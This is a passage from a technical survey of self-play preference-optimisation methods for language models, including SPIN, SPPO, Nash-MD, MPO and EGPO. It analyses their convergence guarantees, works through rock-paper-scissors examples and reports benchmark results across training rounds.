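| SPACE | 25.9 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.9 |

All three gap-based methods peaked and then declined. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, and these drops are too large to be noise. The pattern was less consistent on a Mistral base model without SFT. SPIN varied between 33% and 40% and ended three points below its starting score, while self-play IPO fluctuated around 40% with no clear trend.

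*IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares five self-play methods over five rounds, again starting from Zephyr. Besides SPIN and SPACE, it tests T-SPIN, which also uses answers from earlier versions of the model, and SPIF, which bounds the reward. The fifth method, the paper's own IRIS, changes how strongly it weights individual answers as training proceeds. Scores are averages over ten benchmarks, and the starting model scored 38.35.

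| Method | Best average | Round of best average |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 41.17 | 3 |
| SPIF | 42.40 | 3 |
| SPACE | 42.40 | 5 |
| T-SPIN | 43.56 | 5 |
| IRIS | 44.57 | 5 |

SFT on the full 200,000 dialogues averaged 41.99. SPIN's best average was lower, although Liao and colleagues write that every self-play method surpassed SFT. SPIN used only a quarter of the demonstrations, however. Liao and colleagues' SFT model scored 41% on GSM8K, whereas Chen and colleagues' extra pass of SFT left the score at 26%. How much SPIN adds to SFT evidently depends on how well researchers tune the SFT baseline. Both of these papers promote a competitor to SPIN, but both report that SPIN peaked in its third round.

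### Why a gap-only loss can degrade near its fixed point

Wang and colleagues explain the declines by considering a generated answer identical to the human one. In that case, h = 0 and the loss is log 2 for every policy, so the pair doesn't favor any policy over another. They conclude that the objective becomes meaningless as the model approaches π_data.

This is true of identical answers, but even when two policies match, long answers sampled independently from them will almost never be the same. With unlimited data, the average loss at π_t = π_data is still minimized only at the current policy, so the model should stay there.

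Finite data is a better explanation. Near the fixed point, the two answers in a pair are about equally good, so the "human" label carries almost no information about quality. Yet every pair still starts the round with a weight of 1/2, the same as when the model was poor. The resulting updates would cancel out over unlimited prompts, but with 50,000 prompts and one demonstration for each, a large network can memorise which answer had the label, and the policy changes without improving.

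As with DPO on a fixed dataset, h can grow while both answers become less likely. Wang and colleagues measured this during SPIN's first round, when the model became less likely to give the answers it was supposed to imitate. Liao and colleagues found the same.

SPACE avoids part of the problem by adding two classification losses. With r = log(π/π_t) for each answer and equal numbers of human and generated answers, the loss for a pair is −log σ(r(y)) − log σ(−r(y′)). If the two answers are identical, the loss is smallest at r = 0, so training on the pair keeps the answer's probability at its value under π_t. In Wang and colleagues' run, the probability of human answers rose in the first round, and in each later round it stayed near its level at the start of that round.

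Wang and colleagues also prove that the exact minimiser of this loss is π_data, and that a policy that reaches π_data stays there. SPIN can stay there too, by the first half of SPIN's theorem, although they present this stability as a theoretical advantage over SPIN. However, an exact round of SPACE removes a small error, while an exact round of SPIN at β = 0.1 multiplies it by nine and reverses its sign. Real rounds are far from exact, so this shows only that solving each round more thoroughly could make SPIN less stable.

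### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues, whose result on iterative DPO came up earlier, place SPIN within adversarial imitation learning, which was developed largely for control tasks such as robotics. In this framework, a reward function is trained to score demonstrations above the policy's answers, and the policy is trained to close the gap. SPIN combines these two steps by defining the reward as β·log(π/π_t), so that training the reward also trains the policy. The framework extends to self-play scored by a preference model.

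This view mainly draws attention to the size of the reward, β·log(π/π_t), which SPIN's loss does not bound. SPIF replaces that loss with squared errors that pull the reward towards a fixed positive value on demonstrations and its negative on generated answers, much as IPO sets a finite target for the reward gap.

Li and colleagues also prove a finite-time bound, which SPIN's original theorem lacks. It concerns the duality gap, which here measures how much the reward player and the policy could still gain by changing strategy, and is zero at equilibrium. After K rounds it is at most of order

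(D + B)·R²/√K

where R is the largest reward, D is the largest KL divergence of any policy in the class from the demonstrations, and B is a similar measure for rewards. If R = 1 and D = 10 nats, and leaving out B and the unknown constant, the bound is 5.8 after three rounds. The duality gap cannot exceed 4, so the bound is vacuous. It takes 625 rounds to reach a tenth of that maximum.

The bound covers the average of all the policies but not the last one, and it assumes realisability and an exact solution to each round. It also requires a bounded reward and a linear objective instead of the logistic loss, so it does not apply to SPIN as developers run it.

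The measurements may be more useful than the bound. The size of the gradient fell from about 10⁴ to about 10⁻⁴ during SPIN training, but stayed between 10 and 100 with SPIF. If the DPO-style pair weights σ(−βh) alone caused this drop, βh would be about 19, which at β = 0.1 means a gap h of 190 nats between human and generated answers. That would be the opposite of convergence to π_data, where the two are indistinguishable.

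Li and colleagues tested three models on four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. After three rounds, SPIN's average was within 0.2 points of SFT's on every model, as we would expect if the two methods share a target. SPIF's average was 0.7 to 1.8 points above SFT's.

### Convergence or a vanishing signal

FormulaSPIN, Xie's variant of SPIN, executes each generated formula and compares its result with that of the reference. Formulas with wrong results get full weight in the loss, and those that reach the correct result in a different form get at most a quarter of that weight. The loss excludes exact copies of the reference and formulas that fail to run. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model started at 68.2% exact matches on the test set and reached 70.1%, 72.5%, 74.1% and 74.9% over four rounds. Plain SPIN peaked at 71.9% in the second round and fell to 70.6% by the fourth. Xie reads the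 levelling-off after three to four rounds as convergence and writes that it agrees with SPIN's theory.

The figures for the training formulas, however, suggest that the model had not learned the distribution of reference formulas. In the last round, 76.1% of its formulas matched the reference exactly and 88.3% gave the same result. A model that had learned the distribution should give the same result almost every time, unless many requests are ambiguous. Xie had also raised β to 5.0 and cut the learning rate for the fourth round, as Chen and colleagues did, so a small final gain was likely even if the model had not converged.

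About 24% of the pairs remained in the first round after exact copies and syntax errors were removed, and 22% in the fourth, so a shortage of informative pairs does not explain the plateau well either. The content of the remaining pairs is a bigger problem for plain SPIN. By the fourth round, about half of the formulas that differed from the reference still gave the right result, so about half of the usable pairs would teach the model to avoid a correct formula.

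In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DPO on new preference data raised the final SPIN model's average benchmark score from 63.16 to 64.05. The model could therefore still improve on the same benchmarks, but this does not show whether SPIN had reached the limit set by the demonstrations.

To test convergence directly, one could sample new answers from the final model and train a separate classifier to distinguish them from the demonstrations. If the model had reached π_data, no classifier could beat chance on unseen prompts, whereas the trained classifier should still succeed if training had stalled because the gradient vanished. A flat benchmark average can't distinguish these cases, because a model can stop improving at school mathematics while its answers remain easy to tell from the demonstrations.

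## Self-play towards a Nash policy, guaranteed only on average (SPPO)

SPIN compares the model's answers with fixed demonstrations, so at best the model learns to match them. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, instead uses a preference model to compare the model's answers with each other. It aims for a Nash policy, and a theorem guarantees that the mixture of the policies from all rounds approaches one. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds and evaluated the last policy, which the theorem does not cover. Performance on their main benchmark improved in every round.

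### Circular preferences and the preference game

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and three equally large groups of users. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If a model always gives the same answer, there is another answer that two thirds of users prefer. Voting theorists call this cycle of preferences Condorcet's paradox, and no reward model can represent it.

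A policy that picks each answer a third of the time does better, since it wins exactly half of its comparisons against any other policy. It is a Nash policy, the solution of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to have their own answer preferred. A Nash policy maximises its win rate against its strongest opponent, and this win rate is at least 50% because the opponent can do no better than copy it. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to voting theory in the 1960s, where it is called a maximal lottery.

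A Nash policy mixes answers only when no single answer is preferred by a majority to every alternative. If 51% of users prefer A to each alternative, the policy always gives A, and the other 49% never get an answer they would have chosen. Cai and Zheng prove that in such cases, letting each user pick the best of k samples from a Nash policy may guarantee barely more than a 50% win rate, however large k is. Other policies can guarantee k/(k+1), which is 75% with three samples. So even training that converges exactly to a Nash policy can produce poor results for a large minority of users.

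The duality gap measures how far a policy π is from being a Nash policy. In this game, it is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against π exceeds 50%. The gap is 0 when no opponent beats π more than half the time, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when some opponent always beats π.

### The update and its guarantee

In each round, SPPO's idealised version multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy:

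π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)·exp(η·P(y beats π_t)) / Z_t

Z_t again makes the probabilities add up to one, and η is the step size. Game theorists call this rule multiplicative weights. It also gives the exact solution of a KL-penalised objective with β = 1/η, the latest policy as the reference, and the win rate against that policy as the reward. Iterative DPO with a moving reference has the same form but a fixed reward. In SPPO the reward changes with the opponent, so an answer that wins in one round can lose in the next.

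Wu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 bounds the duality gap of π̄, the equal mixture of π_1 to π_T, where π_1 is the starting model. The gap is O(1/√T) if every round finds the exact solution and η is proportional to 1/√T.

A short derivation shows where the rate comes from. Applying the update T times gives

log π_{T+1}(y) = log π_1(y) + η·Σ P(y beats π_t) − Σ log Z_t

The left side cannot be positive. A policy wins half of its comparisons with itself, so the win rates in each round average 1/2, and they lie between 0 and 1. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) then limits log Z_t to η/2 + η²/8. Substituting this and dividing by ηT bounds the win rate of any response y against the mixture, which gives

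gap of π̄ ≤ 2L/(ηT) + η/4

where L is the largest value of −log π_1(y). The first term shrinks with more rounds, and the second only with a smaller step size, so a longer run needs a smaller η. At the best η the bound is √(2L/T).

### Twelve policies in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is a circular preference with deterministic outcomes, and its Nash policy plays each move a third of the time. The table uses η = 2 and starts from a policy that plays rock half the time. The third column gives the KL divergence of the Nash policy from the current policy.

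| Policy | Rock, paper, scissors (%) | Divergence (nats) | Gap of this policy | Gap of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 25, 25 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 43, 42, 16 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 13, 61, 26 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 9, 20, 71 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 45, 3, 52 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The policy shifts towards paper to beat rock, then towards scissors to beat paper, then back towards rock. By the twelfth policy, the average covers most of a cycle and is close to even. The individual policies spiral outwards, and their divergence from the even mix grows in every round. This happens because the even mix wins exactly half the time against any policy, so the update adds η/2 to the average log-weight of the three moves, while normalising subtracts log Z_t, which is never less than η/2.

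After three policies, the average is slightly worse than the starting policy, because the policies so far cover only a small part of the circle. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound for this example is 0.96 at T = 3 and 0.62 at T = 12, well above the actual gaps.

Each policy also beats the one before it. The twelfth wins 58% of its games against the eleventh but only 44% against the first. A developer who only compares each new model with the previous one would think the run is improving steadily, even though it is moving away from equilibrium.

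If preferences instead follow the Bradley–Terry model, the top-scored response has the highest win rate against every opponent. Its odds then rise in every round, and the last policy converges to always giving it. The theorem's mixture matters only when preferences are at least partly circular, and none of these experiments measures how often they are circular enough to cause cycling.

### The bound at three rounds

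For 1,000 candidate responses that start out equally likely, L is log 1,000, or about 6.9. The bound √(2L/T) is then 2.1 after three rounds and 1.5 after six. Both values are uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. The bound first falls below 1 at 14 rounds and reaches 0.1 after about 1,400.

The proof that Wu and colleagues give is less favourable. It relies on a 1999 theorem by Freund and Schapire, which for this game leads to

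gap of π̄ ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−η))/η + 2L/(ηT)

This bound also needs 14 rounds to fall below 1, whatever the step size, and it takes about 2,700 rounds to reach 0.1.

A thousand candidates is a generous assumption for a language model. In Shen and colleagues' data, the preferred answers had an average log-probability of about −108 nats. With L = 108, the sharper bound stays vacuous for 216 rounds and reaches 0.1 after 21,600. Many possible answers are far less likely than these preferred ones, and Wu and colleagues' proof uses the least likely answer. They describe L as a "(large) constant" and absorb it into the O-notation.

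Using the mixture would also mean keeping every past model. Cai and Zheng list this as a limitation of their own self-play method, which needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to guarantee an error of ε. Three models are easy to keep, but 1,400 models with 7 billion parameters each would need about 20 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A developer could train a single model to imitate the mixture, but the theorem would no longer apply exactly.

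### From the theorem to the training run

Wu and colleagues replace nearly every element of the theorem with something that takes less compute. Their preference model, PairRM, compares two answers to a prompt and can represent circular preferences.

| | In the theorem | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluated | mixture of all policies | last policy |
| Preferences | true probabilities | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters |
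| Win rate against π_t | exact | estimated from five samples |
| Log of the normaliser | log Z_t | η/2 |
| Step size η | 4.3 for three rounds and 1,000 responses | 1,000 |
| Each round | solved exactly | one pass over about 20,000 prompts |

For every prompt, the model writes five answers, and PairRM compares them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers go into the training set, each with its estimated win rate P̂ against the five. The loss for one answer y is

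(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η·(P̂ − 1/2))²

The step size alone removes the guarantee. At η = 1,000, Freund and Schapire's bound never drops below 0.999, even after endless rounds.

The constant η/2 has a large effect too. An answer ties with itself, so the best of five can have an estimated win rate of at most 0.9, which gives its log-ratio a target of 400 nats. But an answer with a log-probability of −108 nats can gain only 108 nats before its probability reaches 1. If PairRM ranks the five answers with complete certainty, computing the normaliser from them instead would give a target of log 5, or 1.6 nats. Wu and colleagues chose η/2 because it suits preferences that are random and circular. They calculate that the correct value for strictly ordered preferences would be close to η.

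A few hundred gradient steps at a low learning rate will not move an answer's log-probability anywhere near 400 nats. The distance to the target therefore hardly changes during a round, and the loss mainly raises the better answer's probability and lowers the worse one's, each in proportion to how far its win rate is from 1/2. This is close to policy gradient with the win rate as the reward, as Wu and colleagues point out. It is a reasonable way to improve a model against a judge, but it doesn't carry out the multiplicative-weights update.

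### Results over three rounds

The starting models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and each round used a different third of them. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of ten. The last row for each model gives the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores for Llama come from *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated the released models.

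| Model and benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard (%) | 12.6 | 18.7 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.21 | 7.49 | 7.59 |
| Mistral, six-test average | 65.7 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 22.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |
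| Llama, Arena-Hard (%) | | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Llama, MT-Bench | | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| Llama, six-test average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The AlpacaEval gains are large for both models, and two thirds of Mistral's came in the first round. Other benchmarks support the later rounds less consistently. Llama's Arena-Hard score fell by 1.2 points, which is within sampling error for 500 prompts. The scores therefore suggest that rounds two and three added nothing on that benchmark, rather than causing the "severe performance collapse" that *S-SPPO* describes.

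The mixture that the theorem covers would have done worse on AlpacaEval than the last policy. Against a fixed opponent, an equal mixture's raw win rate is the average of its members' rates. Mistral's raw win rates were 14.7% at the start and then 23.5%, 27.6% and 31.0%. An equal mixture of all four policies would win 24.2%, so a developer who deployed it to keep the theorem's guarantee would give up nearly seven points. However, the theorem concerns the opponent that is worst for the policy under PairRM's preferences, while AlpacaEval uses one fixed opponent and a different judge.

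### Nine rounds, and a penalty towards the original model

Tang and colleagues repeated SPPO on Mistral with the default settings and continued for nine rounds.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 24.0 | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.4 | 27.4 | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 29.8 | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 2,301 |
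| 6 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.5 | 28.3 | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.9 | 28.3 | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5 | 28.6 | 3,402 |

The length-controlled rate was highest in the third round. Sampling error is about 1.6 points per score, so rounds two to six are hard to tell apart, but the fall to 22.9% in round eight is too large to be noise. Answers kept getting longer and ended twice as long as the starting model's.

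Tang and colleagues suggest that the cause was overoptimisation against PairRM. Another possibility is that they ran out of new prompts. They split the prompts into three subsets and used one per round, so a nine-round run has to reuse prompts from the fourth round, just after the peak.

The answer lengths point to overoptimisation. Answers were already getting longer in the first three rounds, when every prompt was new, and Wu and colleagues warn that PairRM may favour long answers. Reusing prompts also doesn't mean reusing training data, since the model writes new answers each time. However, the timing fits prompt reuse equally well, and the circling seen in rock-paper-scissors could also make a late policy worse. Scoring the policies with PairRM on unseen prompts would help to separate these causes. If the cause is overoptimisation, PairRM should still rank late policies above the third-round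 policy, while GPT-4 ranks them below it. If the model had overfitted to its prompts or was circling, PairRM should rank them lower too. A run with new prompts in every round would test the effect of reuse directly.

RSPO, Tang and colleagues' method, adds a term to SPPO's loss that penalizes moving away from the original model. They tried the usual KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse direction KL(π_ref‖π), and the χ² divergence that χPO uses. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Mistral. Self-BLEU measures how much the model's answers to the same prompt overlap, so a lower score means more varied answers.

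| Penalty | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Self-BLEU after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 0.758 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 25.5 | 32.3 | 34.2 | 0.691 |
| KL in both directions | 23.2 | 27.9 | 35.4 | 0.714 |
| χ² | 26.7 | 28.8 | 30.0 | 0.739 |

With both KL terms, the policy scored lower than plain SPPO after one round but seven points higher after three. On Llama, penalising KL(π‖π_ref) raised the third-round score from 38.8% to 43.7%, but on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model it added only 1.3 points. The penalised game has a different Nash policy, closer to the original model, and its theoretical guarantee applies to the last policy rather than only the average. But the largest gain in the 35.4% run, 7.5 points, came in the third round, so the scores were not levelling off as they would near a limit.

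Some details don't fit the idea that the penalty worked by preventing overoptimisation. The penalised models wrote longer answers than plain SPPO, at 2,286 characters against 2,163 on Mistral and 2,504 against 2,066 on Llama. The penalty also looks weak next to SPPO's targets. If η was still 1,000, as the default settings imply, then in the first round, when a preferred answer is 50 nats above its original log-probability, the loss pulls it up about 14 times as hard as the KL(π‖π_ref) penalty pulls it back. Reducing the weight of the other KL term from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the final score from 35.4% to 32.2%, so part of the best result may reflect choosing among several settings.

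### What explains the three-round gains

The guarantee does not explain which methods improved. Wu and colleagues say that IPO can also find the Nash policy when developers repeat it on the model's own answers. In their experiment, its length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 23.8% to 21.1% and then 20.1% over three rounds, while its answers grew to 2,760 characters. But the third-round IPO policy was better than SPPO's according to PairRM, whose preferences are the ones the theory concerns.

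Accurate estimates of the win rate do not seem to matter much either. Wu and colleagues repeated the run with win rates estimated from only the best and worst answers instead of all five. The scores were 23.9%, 26.9% and 28.3%, almost the same as before, even though the change cuts the largest possible target from 400 nats to 250. If SPPO's success depended on following the multiplicative-weights update closely, the change should have made a difference.

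PairRM's rankings explain more. Sampling 16 answers from the original Mistral model and keeping the one PairRM ranked highest raised the length-controlled win rate from 17.1% to 22.5% without any training, and the chosen answers were shorter on average. Its rankings therefore match GPT-4's often enough to improve the model's answers, and a round of SPPO trains the model to produce similar answers directly. A better preference model should then help more, and in Tang and colleagues' tests on Llama, plain SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter preference model performed about as well as RSPO with PairRM.

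The *S-SPPO* experiments also suggest that label quality matters. PairRM often assigns a high win rate to one of two nearly identical answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues moved the estimated win rates towards 1/2 when the answers were similar. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this raised Llama's score from 35.7% to 38.4% in the first round and from 44.8% to 46.2% in the third, though these differences are not much larger than sampling error. The changed game has the same O(1/√T) guarantee, so the guarantee cannot explain any improvement.

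The form of the loss probably contributes as well. SPPO sets a separate target for each answer, which raises the probability of the better one. DPO's loss does not ensure this. Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO baseline, which used the same prompts and preference model, finished at 22.3%. But another group trained a DPO model for three rounds from the same starting model, also with PairRM, and it scored 26.4%, so part of SPPO's lead over the baseline may come from tuning.

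Wu and colleagues did not report a run that trained on all 60,000 prompts with answers from the starting model only, so it is unclear how much of the gains in rounds two and three came from fresh answers rather than just more training.

Developers could also check how close the last policy is to equilibrium. Every answer that a Nash policy gives wins exactly half the time against the policy itself, so for a policy near equilibrium, PairRM's average scores for the policy's own answers should be nearly equal. After three rounds of SPPO, choosing the answer that PairRM ranked highest out of 16 still raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%. PairRM's scores evidently still distinguished better answers from worse ones, which suggests that the policy was some way from a Nash policy when training stopped.

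## Nash methods whose final policy is guaranteed to converge

SPPO's theorem covers the mixture of all past policies because the individual policies can circle a Nash policy without approaching it. Other methods add a KL penalty towards a reference policy, and their theorems guarantee that the last policy converges. But the penalty changes the policy they converge to, and the proofs allow only small steps. At the penalties used in practice, three exact updates of that size would barely change the policy.

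### How a penalty stops the cycling

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define a game in which each player's payoff is its win rate, minus β times its own KL divergence from π_ref, plus β times its opponent's. They prove that this penalised game has exactly one equilibrium π*, which satisfies

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + P(y beats π*)/β + constant

The simplest way to look for π* is online mirror descent:

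log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ)·log π_t(y) + ηβ·log π_ref(y) + η·P(y beats π_t) + constant

When β = 0, this is SPPO's idealised update. When β > 0, each update also moves the log-probabilities a fraction ηβ of the way back to π_ref.

In rock-paper-scissors with an even reference policy, π* is the even mix. Near π*, one update multiplies the policy's distance from it, measured in log-probabilities, by √((1 − ηβ)² + η²/12), where η is the step size and β is the penalty weight. With η = 2, the distance grows by 15% per update at β = 0 and shrinks by 1.3% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the distance shrinks only if η is below 0.24. Even with the best step size, about 0.12, halving the distance takes roughly 1,160 updates.

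An uneven reference policy shifts the target equilibrium. If π_ref plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the penalised equilibrium at β = 0.1 plays rock 35% of the time, paper 37% and scissors 28%. An opponent that always plays paper beats it 53% of the time. A smaller β brings the target closer to a true Nash policy but slows convergence. For a uniform reference over |Y| responses, Zhou and colleagues' proof implies that the duality gap of π* in the original game is at most 2β·log|Y|. With 1,000 responses, this bound is 0.14 at β = 0.01 and a vacuous 1.4 at β = 0.1.

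### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, changes only the opponent in the mirror-descent update. Responses compete against a blend of π_t and π_ref, whose log-probabilities are the weighted average (1 − ηβ)·log π_t + ηβ·log π_ref, up to a constant. If every update is exact, then

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ)·KL(π*‖π_t) + 2η²

With a constant step size, the bound levels off at 2η/β instead of reaching zero. With a decreasing step size, Munos and colleagues obtain KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T+1)). Unusually, this bound doesn't depend on the number of possible responses or on how rare they are under π_ref.

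The guarantee is still weak for short runs. The equilibrium policy can't do worse than a draw against π_ref in the penalised game, so its divergence from π_ref is at most 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1. A policy that never moved from π_ref would therefore be within 5 nats of π*. The theorem's bound is 200 nats after three updates and takes about 160 updates to fall to 5. It reaches 0.1 nats after about 8,000 updates at β = 0.1 and 800,000 at β = 0.01.

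### Magnetic preference optimisation

In *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), each new policy π maximises its win rate against the current policy π_t, minus two penalties, β·KL(π‖π_ref) and (1/η)·KL(π‖π_t). The first penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy π_ref, which is the "magnet". The theorem used in the paper guarantees that every update divides the latest policy's divergence from π* by at least 1 + ηβ, provided η is at most β/L², where L measures how sharply win rates can change with the opponent. For win rates between 0 and 1, L is at most 1/2, so η can be as large as 4β. With β = 0.01 and η = 0.04, the theorem guarantees that the divergence halves within about 1,730 updates.

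Wang and colleagues also show that this update equals mirror descent on the penalised game with a step size of η/(1 + ηβ). Mirror descent therefore also has a last-iterate guarantee if its step size is small enough, although researchers often describe it as converging only on average.

To reach the Nash policy of the original game, MPO periodically replaces π_ref with the current policy. A moving reference made the policy collapse onto the top-scored response in iterative DPO, but in a game it can remove the bias that the penalty introduces. Near the even mix in rock-paper-scissors, solving one penalised game at β = 0.1 leaves the policy about a third as far from the mix as the original reference policy, and solving three in succession leaves it about 3.5% as far. This is excellent progress per round, but each round would need many updates to solve its game. The theorem gives no rate for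 the sequence of games, and the proof for a fixed replacement schedule lets the number of updates between replacements go to infinity.

To save memory, the version that Wang and colleagues ran also uses the reference policy as the opponent, and replaces both only at the end of each round. The last-iterate theorem does not cover this version. The best policy for a round is proportional to π_ref·exp(P(y beats π_ref)/β), which is exactly SPPO's idealised update with η = 1/β. At β = 0.2, the value in their safety experiments, solving every round perfectly would move a policy near the even mix 76% further from it each time, so better optimisation within each round would not restore the guarantee.

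### Extragradient preference optimisation

Zhou and colleagues' EGPO updates the policy in two stages. A trial update against the current policy produces π′. The method then goes back to π_t and makes the real update against π′:

log π′(y) = (1 − ηβ)·log π_t(y) + ηβ·log π_ref(y) + η·P(y beats π_t) + constant

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ)·log π_t(y) + ηβ·log π_ref(y) + η·P(y beats π′) + constant

The policy responds to the policy its opponent is moving toward, which counteracts the cycling. The table gives the factor by which one update multiplies the distance from the even mix in rock-paper-scissors, with η = 2 and an even reference.

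| β | Mirror descent | Nash-MD | EGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

In this game, EGPO converges even without a penalty. The advantage depends on large steps. At η = 0.1 and β = 0.1, all three methods shrink the distance by about 1% per update.

Zhou and colleagues compare the published guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation) approximates mirror descent by fitting a squared loss to preference pairs.

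| Method | Error after T updates in the penalised game | Policy covered | Updates to reach a gap of ε in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | 1/T | average | 1/ε² |
| SPPO | not given | average | 1/ε² |
| Nash-MD | (1 − ηβ)^T + η/β, or 1/T | last | not given |
| INPO | 1/T | last | not given |
| MPO | 1/(1 + ηβ)^T | last | no finite bound |
| EGPO | (1 − ηβ)^T | last | 1/ε |

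INPO's rate assumes that the policy never moves far from π_ref during training, which Zhou and colleagues say its creators did not verify.

At practical levels of accuracy, the constants make SPPO's guarantee faster than EGPO's, even though the last column suggests the opposite. With ten responses, EGPO's theorem guarantees a duality gap of 0.1 after about 26,000 updates, while the bound for SPPO's mixture guarantees it after about 460. EGPO's full statement also contains a factor of 1/η that the table omits. With ten responses, this factor is at least 21.

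### EGPO's bound with ten responses

The main theorem about EGPO allows for random errors in the estimated win rates. If these errors are independent with variance σ², then

E[KL(π*‖π_T)] ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T·KL(π*‖π_0) + 4σ²·log(3|Y|)/β

provided that η is at most 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1). With ten responses and β = 0.01, the largest permitted step is 0.0476. Each update then shrinks the first term by about 0.048%, so halving it takes about 1,460 updates. Three updates leave 99.86% of it.

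A variance of 0.01 corresponds to estimating each response's win rate from 25 comparisons. The noise term is then about 13.6 nats, while a uniform starting policy is at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, from any target. Reducing the noise term to 0.1 nats would take about 3,400 comparisons for each response, twice per update.

Both figures come from an upper bound and are pessimistic. The step limit in the proof depends on |Y| because the proof bounds the combined effect of a table of win rates by the number of responses. Because no win rate exceeds 1, the same argument works with 1 in place of |Y|. This allows a step of 0.33, which halves the first term in about 210 updates, regardless of the number of responses.

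The noise term can overstate the error by even more. Suppose every comparison is a coin flip and π_ref is uniform, so π* is also uniform. The long-run error, calculated directly, is then about 0.01 nats at a step size of 0.0476, less than a thousandth of the bound. With this much noise, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training improves on a uniform policy, but that is no reason to expect training to fail.

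### Solving each round inexactly

Most of these theorems describe nested optimisation, in which each policy update requires exactly minimising an inner loss. Developers only approximate that minimum, so errors carry over into later updates. Wang and colleagues, for example, took just four gradient steps per batch.

Slow contraction makes this worse. If each inexact solution adds an error e to the divergence, the total error can reach e/(ηβ). At the largest step the theorem allows with ten responses and β = 0.01, an error of 0.001 nats per update can build up to 2.1 nats, almost as far from π* as a uniform policy could be. A three-round run stops before much of this error accumulates, but also before the policy has converged much.

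In EGPO, Zhou and colleagues remove the inner problem by using a version of the IPO loss whose target for a pair of responses is the difference in their win rates against the opponent, divided by β. Under the tabular assumption, and with pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses, one gradient step of the right size on this loss exactly reproduces the theoretical update. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, object that uniform sampling is impractical when the responses are sentences, because almost all of them would be meaningless. Zhou and colleagues approximated it by sampling from the current policy at a high temperature. They also used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the gradient, so their language-model updates were not the ones in the theorem.

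Tiapkin and colleagues study policies whose responses share parameters, as in a neural network. They prove that ordinary self-play policy gradient converges in the last iterate at a linear rate, up to an approximation error, if the penalty towards π_ref is strong enough. Adding a second penalty, towards a recent version of the policy, means the first no longer has to be strong. The proof assumes that a policy far from equilibrium always has a large gradient. This holds for a simple softmax policy under suitable restrictions, but nobody has established it for a large language model.

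### Small games and a two-billion-parameter model

Zhou and colleagues first tested the methods on games with ten responses, random preferences and exact updates. On a logarithmic scale, EGPO's duality gap fell in a straight line, as a linear rate predicts. Nash-MD's gap levelled off above zero, which fits its bound for a constant step size. Mirror descent did about as well as EGPO at larger values of β. EGPO still converged at β = 0.1, where the step size was about twice the theorem's limit. At β = 0.01 the step size was 0.02, so at the predicted rate the gap would take about 69,000 updates to shrink by a factor of a million.

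They then trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for ten epochs (passes over the prompts) at β = 0.1. A second Gemma model supplied the preferences and judged the results. Answers were at most 64 tokens long. The table gives percentage win rates against the reference policy.

| Method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 10 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 62.5 | 74.4 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 77.4 |
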